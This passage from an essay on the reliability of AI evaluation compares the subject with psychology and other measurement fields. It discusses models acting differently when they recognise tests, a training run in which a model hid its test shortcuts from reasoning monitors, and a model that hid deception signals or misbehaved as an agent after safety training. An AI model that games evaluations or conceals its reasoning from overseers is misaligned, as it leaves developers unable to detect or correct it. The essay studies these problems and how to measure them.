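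Studies of people have had similarly mixed results. In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne described how participants may guess what an experiment is about and change their behaviour to suit. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a review of 19 studies that found no single effect of being observed, and an experiment with over 12,000 participants in which telling people the hypothesis didn't alter the results. Neither psychologists nor people testing AI can assume that being studied has no effect, or that it has a particular one.

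Vishwarupe and colleagues express the problem as a difference between two rates:

ED = *P*ₜ − *P*ᵤ

*P*ₜ is how often a behaviour occurs under test-like conditions, and *P*ᵤ is how often it occurs in conditions like ordinary use. The paper proves that an average over both conditions can't reveal the difference between *P*ₜ and *P*ᵤ. For example, one model might always refuse harmful requests in tests and never refuse them in use, while another refuses half the time in both. If half the runs come from each condition, both models refuse 50 per cent of the time. More runs won't distinguish them unless the evaluator records which condition each run came from. In practice, evaluators often have only test runs, which give them no information about *P*ᵤ.

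Whether a model recognizes a test matters more for claims about how often it does something than for claims about what it can do, because a single success shows ability either way. In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests and passes, because the highest acceptable rate is 10 per cent. But if recognizing tests suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the model's rate in use is 25 per cent, and it should have failed.

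Researchers may be wrong to assume that behaviour in a test is a fair sample of behaviour elsewhere, but they can rely less on this assumption if they also observe behaviour outside tests. Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests and changed how its diesel cars ran, but outsiders could measure the same cars on ordinary roads. AI developers can similarly compare test results with samples of real use, if users agree. But Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that some tasks exist only as tests, so there is no ordinary use to compare them with. For example, nobody can sample a model's normal response to a chance to escape human control. This is a serious gap in the evidence about AI, but it has a close human precedent. A bank can't find out how an employee would respond to a chance to steal 10 million dollars by watching how they handle petty cash.

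### When training breaks the link

An indicator is useful only while it tracks the property it is meant to indicate. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a task properly or took a shortcut, such as exploiting a fault in the marking script. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) gives Google's account of a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to this reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

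The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any model that Google released. The 61 per cent figure refers to the frequency of words related to shortcuts. Over the same period, features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 per cent more common.

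If we treat that 26 per cent as the rise in shortcuts, every 1,000 shortcuts at the start became 1,260 by the end. The model mentioned 888 of the original 1,000 and about 801 of the 1,260, so the number it did not mention rose from 112 to about 459. Counting the shortcuts it mentioned would have shown a 10 per cent fall, and counting suspicious words would have shown a 61 per cent fall, even though the number of shortcuts had risen.

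In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Contamination and test preparation in AI are versions of a problem older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that once people know how they are assessed, they start to optimize the measure instead of the goal behind it. People now call this Goodhart's law. Gasser and colleagues, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, mention schools that teach to the test and programmers who write needlessly long code because their managers count lines.

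Education researchers deal with this by comparing gains on an exam that affects schools' reputations with gains on another test that teachers have little reason to prepare for. If only scores on the first exam rise, pupils have probably learned the exam rather than the subject. Google could detect the silent shortcuts because it also had a second indicator, the solutions themselves.

The method needs at least one indicator undistorted by training, which can be hard to guarantee in AI. Kaplan cites a 2025 study of a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved in other ways. Further safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well on chat-style tests, but it kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. An evaluator who had only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had worked.

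Suppose developers want to know whether a system would deceive them if it could get away with it. They have no independent check, comparable to a pathologist's report in medicine, that would settle the question. If they have also trained against every sign of deception they can detect, a clean record may mean that the system is honest or that it has stopped showing the signs, and no existing method can tell which. People also learn to hide their intentions, but a teacher can't directly adjust a pupil's brain thousands of times until every examiner is satisfied. Of the problems considered here, this is the only one without precedent, and only in this extreme form. Better statistics wouldn't solve it, but developers can avoid it by keeping some indicators of deception out of training.

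### Systems that change and systems that are related

A model may change between tests while keeping the same name. Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same access point, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

People change as well, and scientists who follow them for years have to distinguish real change from noise. To detect change in a model, Kaplan adapts the way laboratories check a scale. The evaluator first compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. The evaluator then makes a series of deliberate changes of known strength to find how small a change the test can detect. Finally, when the test finds no change, the evaluator states how large a change the test could have missed.

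Kaplan gives the example of a model whose rate of misaligned answers more than doubles, from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent. If each figure comes from 1,000 answers, the difference between 4 and 9 misaligned answers is about 1.4 standard errors, and chance could easily explain it.

In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the tested model rather than the AI judge, whereas Messing found on AILuminate that the choice of judge mattered most. The studies addressed different questions. Kaplan used the same judge before and after each change, so the bias of a judge that was always too strict would cancel out. Messing wanted scores that would still hold with a different judge. An imperfect judge can therefore be good enough for tracking changes in one model, but usually not for comparing a model with a fixed threshold.

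Dependence among systems is a less familiar problem. Researchers who calibrate a test with item response theory usually treat each system as an independent subject. But many systems were trained on the same web pages, some were trained on each other's answers, and others are modified copies of the same model. Systems related in these ways are likely to make the same mistakes.

The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. If every pair among *n* systems has errors with the same correlation ρ, averaging over them reduces the error only as much as averaging over this many independent systems would:

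*n*ₑ = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred systems are worth about three. Adding more can never raise the figure above 1/ρ, which is 3.3.

AI judges have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that correlated errors left a panel of nine AI judges worth about two independent ones. In the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.3 independent ones. Messing's advice to average over several judges is still sound, but the judges need to differ from one another, and evaluators should expect each extra judge to help less than it would if their errors were independent.

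Judges that share a bias will also agree with each other, which can look like reliability. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, considers tests in which one AI system plays a customer. If it imitates some groups of customers badly, several judges may agree perfectly about the resulting conversations and still be wrong about how real customers would fare.

Pupils in the same class also share a teacher and a textbook, and education researchers have long used statistical models that account for this. Biologists who compare species face a more similar problem, because related species are alike partly because they share ancestors. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein published a way to correct for this using the species' family tree. Evaluators could do something similar with AI systems if they knew how the systems were related, but companies often don't publish what data they used or which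 models they built on. A rule requiring them to disclose this information would help more than a new theory.

### What AI evaluators can do that psychologists can't

In some ways AI is much easier to measure than people are. An evaluator can make exact copies of a system, change one thing in half of them and compare the results, without worrying that the two groups differed from the start. Google's two training runs and Kaplan's known doses both depend on this. Psychologists have to rely on random assignment, or occasionally on twins.

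Evaluators can also repeat a test without the first attempt affecting the second. A person who takes the same exam twice remembers some of the questions, but a model retains nothing from earlier attempts unless the evaluator gives it a memory. Evaluators can therefore estimate an AI system's true score, in the sense of classical test theory, as closely as their budget allows.

Repetition addresses one of the smaller sources of error. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that differences between repeated runs accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in its results. Differences between questions, and between how particular systems handled them, accounted for far more. Repeating one format many times gives a precise average for that format but no information about the others.

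Error bars based only on repeated runs can also mislead readers. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, an 89-task test of AI agents, uses error bars of this kind. Its published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and for differences in the software that connects each model to its tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

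Access to a system's internal activity is the advantage with the least precedent. A developer can read every number in a network, while brain scans give psychologists only a blurred view of a person's brain activity. Kaplan's main experiment shows why this access is useful. Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. In one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, measurements of internal activity shifted steadily as the share rose. But when the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, and they changed clearly only at 90 per cent.

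Kaplan then switched off the reasoning, and the model's answers shifted steadily with the dose, in line with the internal measurements. Someone who tested the model only in its normal mode could have approved it, and a customer who turned off reasoning to save money would have received a model that behaved quite differently.

The internal measurements gave the first sign of a problem, but the second behavioural test showed what they meant. This order is probably typical, because a pattern of activity is hard to interpret on its own. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that apparent signs of recognizing a test may partly reflect the format of the prompt. Researchers therefore have to validate an internal measure much as they would a questionnaire. Outside evaluators usually can't use internal measures, because they don't have access to the internals of closed models.

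### Is the measurement of AI inherently unstable?

Gasser and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from many of the same problems. They call the measurement of AI "inherently unstable" because developers and models keep adapting to the tests. They think better tests would help for a while, but expect every measure to decay under enough pressure. They want regulators to treat oversight as inquiry, by continually checking whether a test still measures what it was designed to measure.

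They think AI is a special case of Goodhart's law because a model can adapt to a test without anyone intervening. They say benchmarks become "direct inputs to the reward function", and models adapt while people are evaluating them. If this were generally true, no test result would stay valid for long, because testing would change the system.

An ordinary benchmark run, by contrast, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The score affects later versions only if developers use it, for example to choose between training methods or to decide what data to add. The essay's examples of contamination, GPT-4 and Llama 2, involve test questions that ended up in the training data, not scores used as rewards. In another case, which Messing describes, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before launching Llama 4 and published only the best score. If the variants were equally good, the best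 score would typically be about two standard errors too high, even though no model had adapted to the test.

Their premise is closer to the truth for some kinds of training. Developers automatically reward models for writing code that passes tests or for getting the right answer to a mathematics problem, and these tasks can closely resemble a benchmark. In Google's accidental run, a measure of misconduct fed directly into training and became less reliable, just as the essay would predict. But people had built that training process and could repair it. What the premise describes can happen to a measure, but developers have some control over which measures it happens to.

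Decay isn't inevitable in every respect either. After years of competition on ImageNet, its ranking of models still held on new images, although their scores didn't. That is of limited help to regulators, who usually need to know how well a model performs, not just how it ranks.

The essay's practical proposals are stronger than its premise, because even slow adaptation through human decisions can ruin a test. Gasser and colleagues suggest that benchmarks should expire unless somebody validates them again, and that evaluators with different incentives should check each other's work. They also want more attention to deployed systems, which they say are monitored far less than systems awaiting release. Signs that a test is losing validity would include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, or that rise while real-world results don't improve.

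But noticing that scores and real-world results have diverged requires measuring both. The essay ends with the Hubble Space Telescope, whose main mirror was the wrong shape by about two microns. The mirror passed its tests before launch because the instruments were badly calibrated, and nobody made an effective independent check. Blurred photographs revealed the fault, and because the error was consistent, engineers could identify and correct it. In that case, inquiry succeeded by adding a second measurement whose errors were independent of those in the first.
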